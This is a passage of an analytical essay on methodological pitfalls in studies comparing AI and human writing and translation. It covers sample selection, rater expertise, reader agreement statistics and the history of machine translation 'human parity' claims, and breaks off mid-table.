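The explanation at the end of the Times quiz described a line from *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone," as clunky and attributed this to McCarthy's dislike of punctuation. Persico-Shammas (2026) replies in *LLM Creative Writing* that the wording is deliberate, because the line is spoken by the judge and this is how he talks. Quiz takers see only an odd sentence, without the many chapters that get a reader of the novel used to the judge's voice.

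The excerpt from Bishop's poem leaves out even more. It describes a huge old fish that does not fight when the speaker catches it. Later in the poem, the speaker sees five old hooks in the fish's lip, left from earlier escapes, and lets it go. Readers of the excerpt could judge the description but not how Bishop uses it in the rest of the poem.

Mauk argues in *a simple question about ai and art* that people don't buy single paragraphs. A novelist has to follow several characters from scene to scene and invent plot twists that make sense, and a test of paragraphs measures neither skill. He also suspects that clear prose and simple rhetorical devices count for more in a standalone paragraph than in one from a longer work. The data visualization site FlowingData also expects longer passages to favour humans, at least for now.

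None of the writers tested these predictions, and two results are reasons for caution. Participants in the Villanova study read whole stories and still rated ChatGPT's higher. At the length Lawrence tested, the authors' lead disappeared within two years.

Mediocre human writing can also benefit when readers lack context. A commenter on Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names. According to the commenter, the students consistently preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent, even though they had each poem in full.

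A reasonable defence of short texts is that people read many of them. They see captions, product descriptions and social media posts every day, and may decide whether to buy a book from its first paragraph. SmarterX reports that the quiz's supporters thought a sentence-level preference for AI prose was significant in itself. For a company that wants product descriptions, 60-word texts are the right length to test.

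But the human texts should then be product descriptions by copywriters, not excerpts from *Wolf Hall*. Lawrence's test fits the defence better because readers saw complete stories.

### Picking the best AI text

Suppose an AI and a group of human writers produce texts with the same distribution of quality. A researcher generates 20 AI texts, picks the best and compares it with one randomly chosen human text. The human text wins only if it is the best of all 21, which happens 1 time in 21. The AI therefore wins about 95% of such comparisons, even though its texts are no better on average.

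That figure is for a researcher who can always tell which text the raters will like most. If the researcher's judgment correlates at 0.5 with the raters' opinion, the AI wins about 75% of the time, still far above the 50% that equal ability should produce.

Selection can help the human side just as much. If an AI writes as well as the people who submit to a magazine, its first attempt would beat the best of 100 submissions only about 1% of the time. Readers can allow for this only if researchers report how many texts each side produced and who chose among them.

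Discarding failures is a less obvious kind of selection. Bard produced nothing usable in the original version of the test by Carolus and colleagues, so they left it out. They considered giving it zeros instead, which would have cut the chatbots' average score by a quarter, since Bard would have had 11 of the 44 sessions. The same cut in Koivisto and Grassini's study would have lowered the chatbots' average rating from 2.91 to 2.18, below the human average of 2.47. Leaving Bard out makes sense for measuring how creative a working chatbot's ideas are, but less sense for estimating what someone who opens a random chatbot will get.

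Prompts also affect the quality of AI samples. Lawrence recalled that the prompt for one of his AI stories asked for little more than a 350-word fantasy story about a demon, in a modern setting and a more literary style. One commenter who had run similar experiments said that more sophisticated prompts produce much better stories. A writer at the technology site Techdirt prepares detailed instructions for the AI because the writer finds that simply asking for a Techdirt article produces bland text. Training can matter even more than prompting. *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that expert readers who usually preferred human writing often preferred the AI's once researchers had fine-tuned it on an author's books.

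A simple prompt shows what a casual user would probably get, and an elaborate one comes closer to showing what the model can do. The more work a person puts into prompting, selecting and editing the text, the more the result measures that person as well as the AI. One way to deal with this is to treat joint work as a separate category. *Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026) discusses a 2024 literary competition, with Park as head judge, that accepted human, AI and hybrid works.

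### Human samples that contain AI text

Participants in online studies can use chatbots. If some of them paste in AI answers, the researchers are partly comparing AI with AI, which moves the result closer to a tie.

Suppose an AI beats genuine human texts 70% of the time, but 30% of the supposedly human texts come from the same AI. It wins half of its comparisons with those texts, so its measured win rate is 64% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%). An AI that wins only 30% of the time against genuine human texts would appear to win 36%. Contamination therefore moves the measured win rate toward 50%, whether the AI is better or worse than the human writers. The effect is harder to predict if people use AI to improve their own drafts, because the result may be better than either could produce alone.

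Carolus and colleagues do not mention any check for AI use in the main text of their article. Two minutes per object allows much more time to consult a chatbot than 30 seconds, so copying could explain some of the improvement in people's best ideas. It probably does not explain all of it, because copying whole lists would also have raised people's average scores, which did not rise significantly.

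Stories that researchers collect through open submissions carry a similar risk. An editor told Tures about sorting through thousands of low-quality AI stories, including 12 slightly different versions of the same one. Nearly every publication Tures submits short stories to has an AI policy, but editors often have only the author's word that a person wrote the text.

Older texts avoid this problem. The human passages in the Times quiz first appeared between 1940 and 2009, before chatbots could have written them. But because these works are old and famous, Claude had probably seen them, and much commentary on them, during training. New texts written under supervision would avoid both problems, though supervision costs money and usually means fewer writers and less time for each.

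## Expert and lay raters

Trained writers and ordinary readers can pick different winners from the same pairs of texts, so a study's result may depend on how many of each the researchers choose as judges.

### Imitating 50 authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang. The figures below come from a 2026 version with more lay readers than an earlier one.

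Of the 28 human writers, 27 had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American degree in creative writing. For each author imitated, three of them each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. They were given 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of a real passage to recreate. They could choose whom to imitate, which partly answers Wageman's objection that people write worse in a borrowed style.

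The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models. In the prompting condition, the models received the same instructions as the writers, which produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, for a total of 90 pairs. GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward or inconsistent wording in the fine-tuned excerpts before readers saw them.

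The 28 writers also served as the expert raters, though none judged their own work. The lay raters were 516 people with college degrees, recruited on Prolific and born in the United States or Britain. Three experts and 19 lay readers (21 in the fine-tuning condition) judged each pair blind. They chose which excerpt was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, they also saw the author's original passage. The experts made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

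| | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: kappa | Lay readers: odds ratio | Lay readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 0.54 | 16.65 | 0.26 |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 0.67 | 5.42 | 0.12 |

Odds ratios above 1 favour the AI. When the AI was only prompted, the experts clearly preferred the human excerpts on both style and writing quality. The lay readers had no significant preference on style but thought the AI's excerpts were better written. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its excerpts on both questions, the lay readers by a wider margin.

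The fine-tuning result rests on only 30 AI excerpts. The confidence intervals allow for differences between readers, but not for luck in which excerpts the models produced. This matters most for the experts' judgment of quality, where the AI's lead was smallest. Besides the training, the two conditions also differ in that the fine-tuned texts imitate fewer authors and all come from one model.

### What an odds ratio of 8.16 means

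Experts chose the AI 74% of the time. The odds ratio of 8.16 can be misread as odds of 8.16 to 1, which would mean that they chose it 89% of the time (8.16 ÷ 9.16).

The difference comes from how Chakrabarty and colleagues entered the judgments into their statistical model. Each judgment takes up two rows, one for the AI excerpt and one for the human excerpt, and each row records whether the reader chose that excerpt. If readers choose the AI with probability p, the odds in the AI rows are p ÷ (1 − p) and the odds in the human rows are (1 − p) ÷ p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

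OR = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

The ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. Taking the square root and solving for p gives:

p = √OR ÷ (1 + √OR)

Experts chose the fine-tuned AI's style almost three times as often as the human writers', or about 74% of the time (√8.16 ≈ 2.86, and 2.86 ÷ 3.86 ≈ 0.74). The paper's phrase "8-fold preference for AI" is therefore easy to misread.

The formula reproduces all four published win rates for fine-tuned AI. The prompting condition is slightly more complicated because it has three models, and the researchers averaged their log odds, which is not quite the same as averaging their win rates. On quality, the formula still matches the averages of the three models' published win rates, converting the experts' 0.13 to 27% and the lay readers' 1.82 to 57%.

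| AI win rate | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |

The prompted AI models differed widely, which their averages don't show. On quality, experts chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%), so they may have considered it about as good as the human writers. They chose GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 19% of the time each. Lay readers chose GPT-4o 62% of the time, Claude 60% and Gemini 50%. GPT-4o tied for last among experts but ranked first among lay readers, although its lead over Claude there is small enough to be chance.

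### Counting votes or pairs

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion study with the same 28 experts and a smaller panel of 131 lay readers. In comparisons with prompted AI, experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs, with each pair decided by the majority of three experts. The win rates above imply 73%, which is a share of individual votes.

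The size of the lay panel also affected the conclusions. In the companion study, the fine-tuned AI won 62.2% of pairs on quality with experts and 68.9% with lay readers, a difference that was not significant. With only 90 pairs, a 7-point gap is about one standard error, so a real difference of this size would usually go undetected. The study with 516 lay readers found a highly significant gap of 12 points.

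### How the mix of raters changes the winner

Some researchers combine all their raters' judgments into a single score. If experts choose prompted AI 27.3% of the time and lay readers 57.4%, that score depends on how many judgments come from each group.

| Whose judgments count | AI win rate on quality |
|---|---|
| Experts only | 27% |
| Equal numbers of experts and lay readers | 42% |
| 3 experts and 19 lay readers, as for each pair in the study | 53% |
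| 28 experts and 516 lay readers, with equal weight for each person | 56% |
| Lay readers only | 57% |

The AI loses when experts and lay readers are equal in number and wins with the other two mixtures, although the texts and each reader's preferences are the same in all three. The result switches when experts supply about a quarter of the judgments. A newspaper could therefore report that "readers" preferred either the AI or the human texts, depending on which readers were easiest for the researchers to recruit.

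After fine-tuning, both expert and lay raters chose the AI output more than half the time, so the mix of raters cannot change which side wins. It only affects where the AI's win rate on quality falls between 58% and 70%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues separate expert and lay judgments in their main results but combine them when they compare authors. They report that the fine-tuned AI won more than half the judgments on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. This result mostly reflects the views of lay readers, who made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author. Even if all nine expert judgments for an author went to the human writers, the AI would win a majority with 37 of the 63 lay votes.

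### What low agreement means

The kappas in the first table show that experts agreed with each other much more than lay readers did. For the quality of prompted AI, the experts' kappa of 0.41 implies that two experts chose the same excerpt in about 77% of pairs, compared with 60% by chance. Two lay readers did so in about 55% of pairs, compared with 51% by chance, so one lay reader's choice barely helps predict another's.

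Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement among lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to prevent it by asking for written reasons and excluding anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the reasons. When lay readers judged the style of the fine-tuned excerpts, their kappa rose to 0.26, so people recruited in the same way could agree more when the difference was clearer. The researchers had expected low agreement because ordinary readers have diverse tastes.

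Low agreement between individuals does not make the panel's average useless. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average of k raters would correlate with the average of another k raters of the same kind:

reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between two single raters. Using kappa as a rough substitute for r gives a reliability of 0.62 for the 19 lay readers who judged each pair and 0.68 for the three experts, so the two panels were about equally repeatable. With only three lay readers per pair, the reliability would have been 0.21.

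Expert raters may still be the cheaper way to get a consistent answer, even though each one costs more. But a consistent answer can be wrong, and a large lay panel can be consistent too.

### Poems judged by lay readers

Many well-known results come from lay readers alone. One of them, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), is now dated because it tested ChatGPT 3.5. The study used five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced for each, regardless of quality.

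In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and judged which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. More than 90% of them read poetry no more than a few times a year.

Another 696 people rated ten of the poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that people had written all the poems, told another that AI had written them all, and told the third nothing about who wrote them. On overall quality, the AI poems averaged about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and each of the five AI poems scored higher than all five human ones. The AI poems scored significantly higher on every quality except originality. Telling people that AI had written the poems lowered their ratings of both the AI and the human poems.

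With only ten poems, the choice of poems matters a lot. Readers compared imitations of five poets with real poems by five others, so part of the gap could reflect which poets were imitated.

Porter and Machery's explanation, which Nature Asia summarized in a press release, is that the AI poems were more direct and easier to understand. Readers expected to like human poems more, so when they liked a poem, they took that as a sign that a person had written it.

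Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all 50 of ChatGPT's poems and found hardly an original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in them (*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, 2024). One of the supposed imitations of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing.

Davis also showed that a simple rule can tell the two kinds of poem apart. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if the poem is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of each kind, and most of the human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's sonnets. The poems are therefore not "indistinguishable", although these readers could not tell them apart without practice. Davis expects that people would do very well after seeing five examples of each kind, though he did not test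 this.

Davis's third criticism is that most of the poets chosen for comparison did not write for a mass audience, and several are difficult. He suggests that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have been more popular with the same readers.

Davis knew which poems came from ChatGPT when he judged them, so his low opinion of their quality is not a blind expert rating, but anyone can check the rhyme rule. The study had no expert panel, so nobody can tell from its data whether poets or critics would have reversed the result.

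The economist Tyler Cowen shared the paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the paper's title. He added that "pointing out the poor quality of human taste" does little to reduce the importance of the result. Davis partly agrees. He thinks it is close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, but also that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable.

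Cowen and Davis mostly disagree about which question matters. Cowen is right about what people will choose to read, since people with poor taste also choose what to read. But the taste of people who seldom read poems is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT 3.5 wrote better poetry than Whitman, so Davis's objection is serious on that question.

### Better perception

The panels may disagree because experts notice real features of a text that other readers miss. In the study of imitated authors, experts often cited the same details to support their choices. All three who compared a human imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte with one by GPT-4o preferred the human version. Two criticized GPT-4o's comparison of a stretch of time to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two criticized its comparison of email subject lines to tarot cards.

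Lay readers sometimes missed what the writer was trying to do. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for very long sentences. When judging style, lay readers chose the prompted AI's writing 51% of the time, even with the original passage in front of them. Experts chose it 29% of the time and agreed fairly well with each other.

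Clichés seem to be part of what the experts noticed. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more AI-like. Cliché density accounted for 16% of that link, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning, so most of the link had other causes. The experts may also have recognized some texts as AI writing and marked them down for it, in which case they were reacting to the source as well as the prose.

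### Trained convention

A less flattering explanation for experts' agreement is that they learned the same rules. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl's account of how creative writing teaching in America moved from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Judges trained in different decades might rank the same two texts differently, yet agree closely with those they trained alongside.

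The expert panel was narrow. Its members all lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35 years old, and came mostly from a few leading programs. They had also written the human excerpts. They didn't judge their own work, but they did judge the work of people with the same training. Romance editors, or novelists from another country, might have been less impressed by those excerpts.

The fine-tuning result counts against this explanation. If the experts had favoured the kind of writing their programs teach, they should have continued to prefer their colleagues' excerpts, but they chose the AI's 58% of the time on quality. The explanation could still hold if the experts were applying the same conventions to an AI that had learned them better, since the fine-tuned models were imitating authors admired in creative-writing programs, such as George Saunders and Marilynne Robinson.

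Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts after revealing which excerpts AI had written. Several said they had lost confidence in their taste. One worried that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. But the researchers had shown each writer 15 pairs in which the AI had won, ten of them against the writer's own work. That selection would shake most people's confidence, even if the AI had lost most of its other comparisons.

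### Different questions

The two panels may also have judged the texts by different criteria. Lay readers often said they chose a text because it flowed well, was well organized or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often discussed the narrator's voice, imagery and sentence structure. If one person wants a clear story and another wants a distinctive voice, both can judge accurately and still choose different texts.

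The usual preferences were reversed in a second Tulathimutte pair, which compared the same human excerpt with one by the fine-tuned AI. The AI excerpt was full of jokes, internet slang and long, crowded sentences. All three experts chose it and praised its voice. A lay reader found it hard to follow, had to reread it, and preferred the simpler language of the human excerpt. Both the experts and the lay reader were looking for the same qualities as usual, so a preference for or against AI may be a side effect of a preference for a certain kind of prose.

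The wording of the task probably added to the confusion. Readers had to choose the text with better writing quality, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. A lay reader who rewards smooth, clear prose is following these instructions closely, while an expert who prefers a strange but memorable voice has to count that voice as effectiveness.

The gap between experts and lay readers was smaller on the question about style, which was more specific because readers could compare both texts with an original. The gap was 22 points instead of 30 with prompted AI, and 6 instead of 12 after fine-tuning. If the two groups disagreed only because they were answering different questions, a more specific question should have removed the gap. Since some of it remained, perception or convention probably explains part of the disagreement.

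These explanations are compatible, and the data cannot show how much each contributes. Researchers could ask both panels which text they enjoyed more and which one a good editor would choose. If lay readers gave the same answer as the experts to the second question, that would suggest they notice the same qualities but care less about them. Training lay readers to spot clichés and retesting them would also help distinguish perception from taste, although they might just learn to repeat the trainer's preferences.

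### Experts who agree and are wrong

Website testing shows why agreement among experts is not enough reason to let them decide, although the usual argument for experts is that they know more and agree more. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a web page and counts how many in each group buy something or sign up. The winner can be measured, unlike in a contest between two stories.

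In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 specialists with at least two years of A/B testing experience to predict the winners of 50 real A/B tests from screenshots. All 50 tests had statistically significant results. The original version had won 25 of them, and the new version had won the other 25. The specialists' individual predictions were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 tests. They did no better when they felt confident.

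The specialists nevertheless agreed well with each other. Their kappa was 0.53, in the same range as the literary experts' 0.41 to 0.67, while the kappa between the specialists' predictions and the real results was −0.03. The 15 specialists supplied about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (15 divided by 1 + 14 × 0.54, where 0.54 is the correlation between their answers). Their errors overlapped so much that adding more people with the same beliefs would hardly have helped.

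The result comes from a company studying its own product, an AI that makes the same kind of prediction. Dooskin discloses this conflict of interest and calls the finding exploratory. The confidence interval for the specialists' accuracy runs from about 38% to 59%, so they may have had a little skill. The paper also cites an older survey with a similar result. More than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. They averaged 2.3 correct predictions, and none won the prize.

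The comparison with literature is limited because the tasks differed. The website specialists had to predict what thousands of strangers would do, and a screenshot may not contain enough information for that. The literary experts only had to judge which text was better written. Their kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, and experts can agree because they share a mistake. The website result also suggests that people who are skilled at making something can't necessarily predict what the public will choose, so trained writers may not be able to tell a publisher which book will sell.

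### Whose judgment to use

Expert ratings should decide the comparison when a text can contain errors that lay readers cannot see, such as a wrong dose in a medical letter. Similarly, checking a translation against the original requires someone who reads both languages, such as a professional translator. Adding more lay raters would not solve this problem, because they would miss the same errors.

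The case for expert raters is weaker for fiction and poetry, because these are written partly for readers to enjoy. Experts are the right panel for judging whether AI could win a literary prize or satisfy the editor of a literary magazine, but a study of what the public would enjoy calls for lay readers who resemble that public. College graduates on Prolific, people who buy literary novels, and romance readers are different groups.

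Lay judgments also matter to whether copying a book is fair use, because American courts consider the effect on the market for the original. In a 2025 case against Meta, the judge ruled for the company but accepted that large numbers of AI-written books could harm authors by taking their sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their lay readers are more relevant here than their experts because the lay readers are more like the people who buy books. They add that raw AI text in an author's style cost a median of $81 per 100,000 words, compared with about $25,000 for the writers in their study, although the $81 excludes the cost of turning excerpts into a novel.

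The lay panel is the better choice for that purpose, but its votes do not measure sales. The readers were paid to compare excerpts of at most 450 words, and they did not know that AI had written half of them. A book buyer chooses whole books, sees the author's name and spends their own money. The researchers also cite the New York Times quiz as support, but its result depended heavily on one of its five pairs.

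## Machine translation, where changing the raters changed the verdict

Expert and lay readers of fiction may disagree because they want different things from a story. Taste matters less in judging a translation, because raters can check it against the original. Even so, judgments of whether machines translate as well as people have depended on who the raters were and how much of the text they saw.

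### Microsoft's claim of parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, March 2018) reported that a new Microsoft system had reached "human parity". The test sentences came from a set of 2,001 that the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used in its yearly competition between translation systems in 2017. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the surrounding article, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

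| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, ordered by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Human translation supplied with the WMT test | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference, at the usual 0.05 threshold, between ratings of the machine and human translations. Too few ratings can hide a real difference, but here each translation received at least 1,827. After adjustment for each rater's strictness, the machine translation scored only 0.017 standard deviations higher than the new human translation. If the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.08. The true interval is wider because the same workers rated the same sentences in several rounds, but the raters evidently saw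 little difference.

The choice of human baseline made a large difference. Microsoft's system would have won by 6.9 points against the translation supplied with the test, which contained known errors. Microsoft ordered a better translation, which made the test harder for its system.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested Microsoft's best system against the same new human translation. They used only articles first written in Chinese and hired eight professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. In a blind test, the translators picked the better of the two versions or called a tie. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese text in front of them, and four judged fluency from the English alone. All eight judged both single sentences and whole articles.

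| What the translators judged | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences (p = 0.24), but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. When judging fluency, they preferred the human translations in both cases.

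The change in the accuracy results is probably not due to chance. Excluding ties, the human share rises from 46% to 58%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors if the roughly 200 judgments in each row are independent. They are not fully independent, because two translators judged each text, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

Microsoft's system translated every sentence separately, which explains why it fared worse when raters saw the surrounding text. One article described an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The system translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

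When the professionals saw single sentences, as the crowd workers had, they chose the machine translation slightly more often for accuracy. Replacing crowd workers with professionals was therefore not enough to reverse Microsoft's result on that measure.

### Professional translators and translated sources

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested how rater skill affected the rankings. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers without translation qualifications ranked three translations of the same sentences: Microsoft's human version, Microsoft's machine version and Google Translate's. The 503 sentences came from 49 articles and appeared in their original order, with the neighbouring sentences visible. The rankings produced 6,675 pairwise judgments, which the researchers converted into scores using TrueSkill, a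 method for calculating ratings from pairwise comparisons.

| Raters and source texts | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, articles written in Chinese | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Non-experts, articles written in Chinese | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |
| All raters, articles translated from English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

For articles written in Chinese, the human translation's lead over Microsoft's system was significant among the professionals but not among the non-experts. The professionals also agreed with each other more (kappa 0.25, compared with 0.13), and more consistent rankings push all the scores apart, so it is fairer to measure the human lead as a share of Microsoft's lead over Google. That share was still about twice as large for the professionals (23%) as for the non-experts (12%), but there were only two professionals, so personal taste could explain part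 of the difference.

The last row of the table concerns a flaw in the test set. Half of the Chinese sentences were translations of English news, and Microsoft's system had to translate them back into English. Translators tend to simplify, which makes their output easier for a machine to translate. The sentences originally written in Chinese had about 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated ones.

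Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's crowd workers. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points higher out of 100. This difference narrowly missed significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) but was significant in a model of these sentences alone. On sentences that had been translated into Chinese from English, the machine scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. Removing the translated half was therefore enough to undermine the parity claim, even with the same raters and no context.

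The machine may have caught up on the translated half because the source texts were simpler, because the human translations were weaker, or both. Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors and mistranslations in Microsoft's human versions of that half, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had been correcting machine output.

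### A second professional translation

The two teams later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered another professional translation of the Chinese articles from a different company, which edited it heavily to make the English fluent. Professional translators then compared this new translation with Microsoft's machine version and the earlier human version.

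When judging whole articles for accuracy, the raters preferred the earlier human translation to the new one by 64% to 27%. They preferred the earlier translation to the machine's by a smaller margin, 52% to 37%. Two professional translations of the same news can therefore differ more in rated accuracy than a professional translation and a machine translation.

Raters comparing whole articles preferred the new translation to the machine's for accuracy by 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company that had ordered this translation first could have reported parity on accuracy, even with professional raters and full context. But the raters preferred the new translation for fluency by 61% to 18%.

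An error count suggests why. One bilingual team member checked 150 sentences in each version without knowing its source. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 sentences, the new human translation in 103 and the earlier one in 81. The new human translation left out meaningful words in 62 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine translation, so the editors apparently gained fluency by dropping content.

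### Marking errors instead of choosing a favourite

When raters only state a preference, researchers can't tell why they chose one translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) instead had professional translators mark up to five errors per segment (usually a sentence), a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, and a small punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower scores are better. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases, each counted as a minor error, scores 7.

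The Google team applied the method to translations from the 2020 WMT competition: 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each in ten versions that included human ones. Six professionals per language pair marked errors, with three of them on every segment. Another six professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the results for Chinese into English:

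| Translation | Original WMT rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not ranked | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8th | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked VolcTrans first and the human translation last. They compared each version with another English translation rather than with the Chinese source, which may have contributed to that ranking. The 0–6 ratings avoid this problem because crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and saw the same source text and context. The crowd workers still rated a machine highest, while the professionals rated both human versions above every machine.

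Crowd workers seem to reward literal translations, which are easy to check. For German, linguists had reworded an existing human translation as freely as they could. This reworded version came last of ten in the original WMT ranking, but the professionals placed it above all seven machine systems. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same preference for literal machine output among crowd workers judging German-to-English translations.

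Human translations ranked first under error marking, as they had in the professionals' simple ratings, but error marking separated them more clearly from the machine translations. In German, machines lost about four times as many points as people for mistranslation, while people lost more than machines for adding material that was not in the original.

A different choice of weights could in principle change the winner, but it would not do so here. If major errors counted for only 1 point, Human B would still beat VolcTrans by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. The raters' strictness varied more. In Chinese to English, the harshest gave an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. But each rater marked all ten versions of the same articles, so a harsh rater penalised people and machines alike. A more basic limitation is that the method counts faults and gives no credit for an elegant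 solution to a difficult phrase.

### How much each cause explains

Four explanations for the reversal are unskilled raters, missing context, weak human translations and source texts that were themselves translations. Each row below compares the human translation's lead over a machine before and after one change. A negative number means the machine led.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
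| Non-experts to professionals | TrueSkill points (Microsoft's system) | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| Crowd workers to professionals | 0–6 scale (Human B and VolcTrans) | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Single sentences to whole articles, earlier human translation | Percentage points, accuracy | −8 | 15 |
| Single sentences to whole articles, heavily edited human translation | Percentage points, accuracy | 12 | 9 |
| WMT's human translation to Microsoft's new one | 0–100 scale | −6.9 | −0.5 |
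| Sources translated from English to sources written in Chinese | 0–100 scale | Slightly below 0 | About 5 |

The measures differ, so it is impossible to add the effects together or assign each cause a percentage of the reversal.

The evidence on rater skill is the strongest because Freitag and colleagues changed the raters and kept the translations, scale and context the same. Their result shows that crowd workers can fail to notice when human translations are better. But they tested later systems than Microsoft's, so their result can't be used to estimate how much of a human advantage crowd workers missed in 2018.

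The evidence on context is less consistent. Showing raters whole articles helped the earlier human translation a great deal but did not help the heavily edited one. Four translators judged accuracy in each comparison, so individual tastes may explain some of that difference. A translation that has lost content may also benefit less when raters see the whole article.

The quality of the human translation had a large effect on the results in both tests that varied it. Better raters cannot solve this problem as they can the others, because an expert's correct preference for a machine translation over a poor human one does not show that the machine matches good translators.

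### Where machines stand now

WMT has since adopted most of the critics' recommendations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used professional raters, whole documents and texts first written in the source language. The organisers also selected difficult news, social media posts and speech. For most languages, the raters used Error Span Annotation, in which they marked errors and gave an overall score. They used MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese.

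Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Translations in the same group do not differ significantly, and those in a lower group are significantly worse.

| Group of the human translation | Language pairs |
|---|---|
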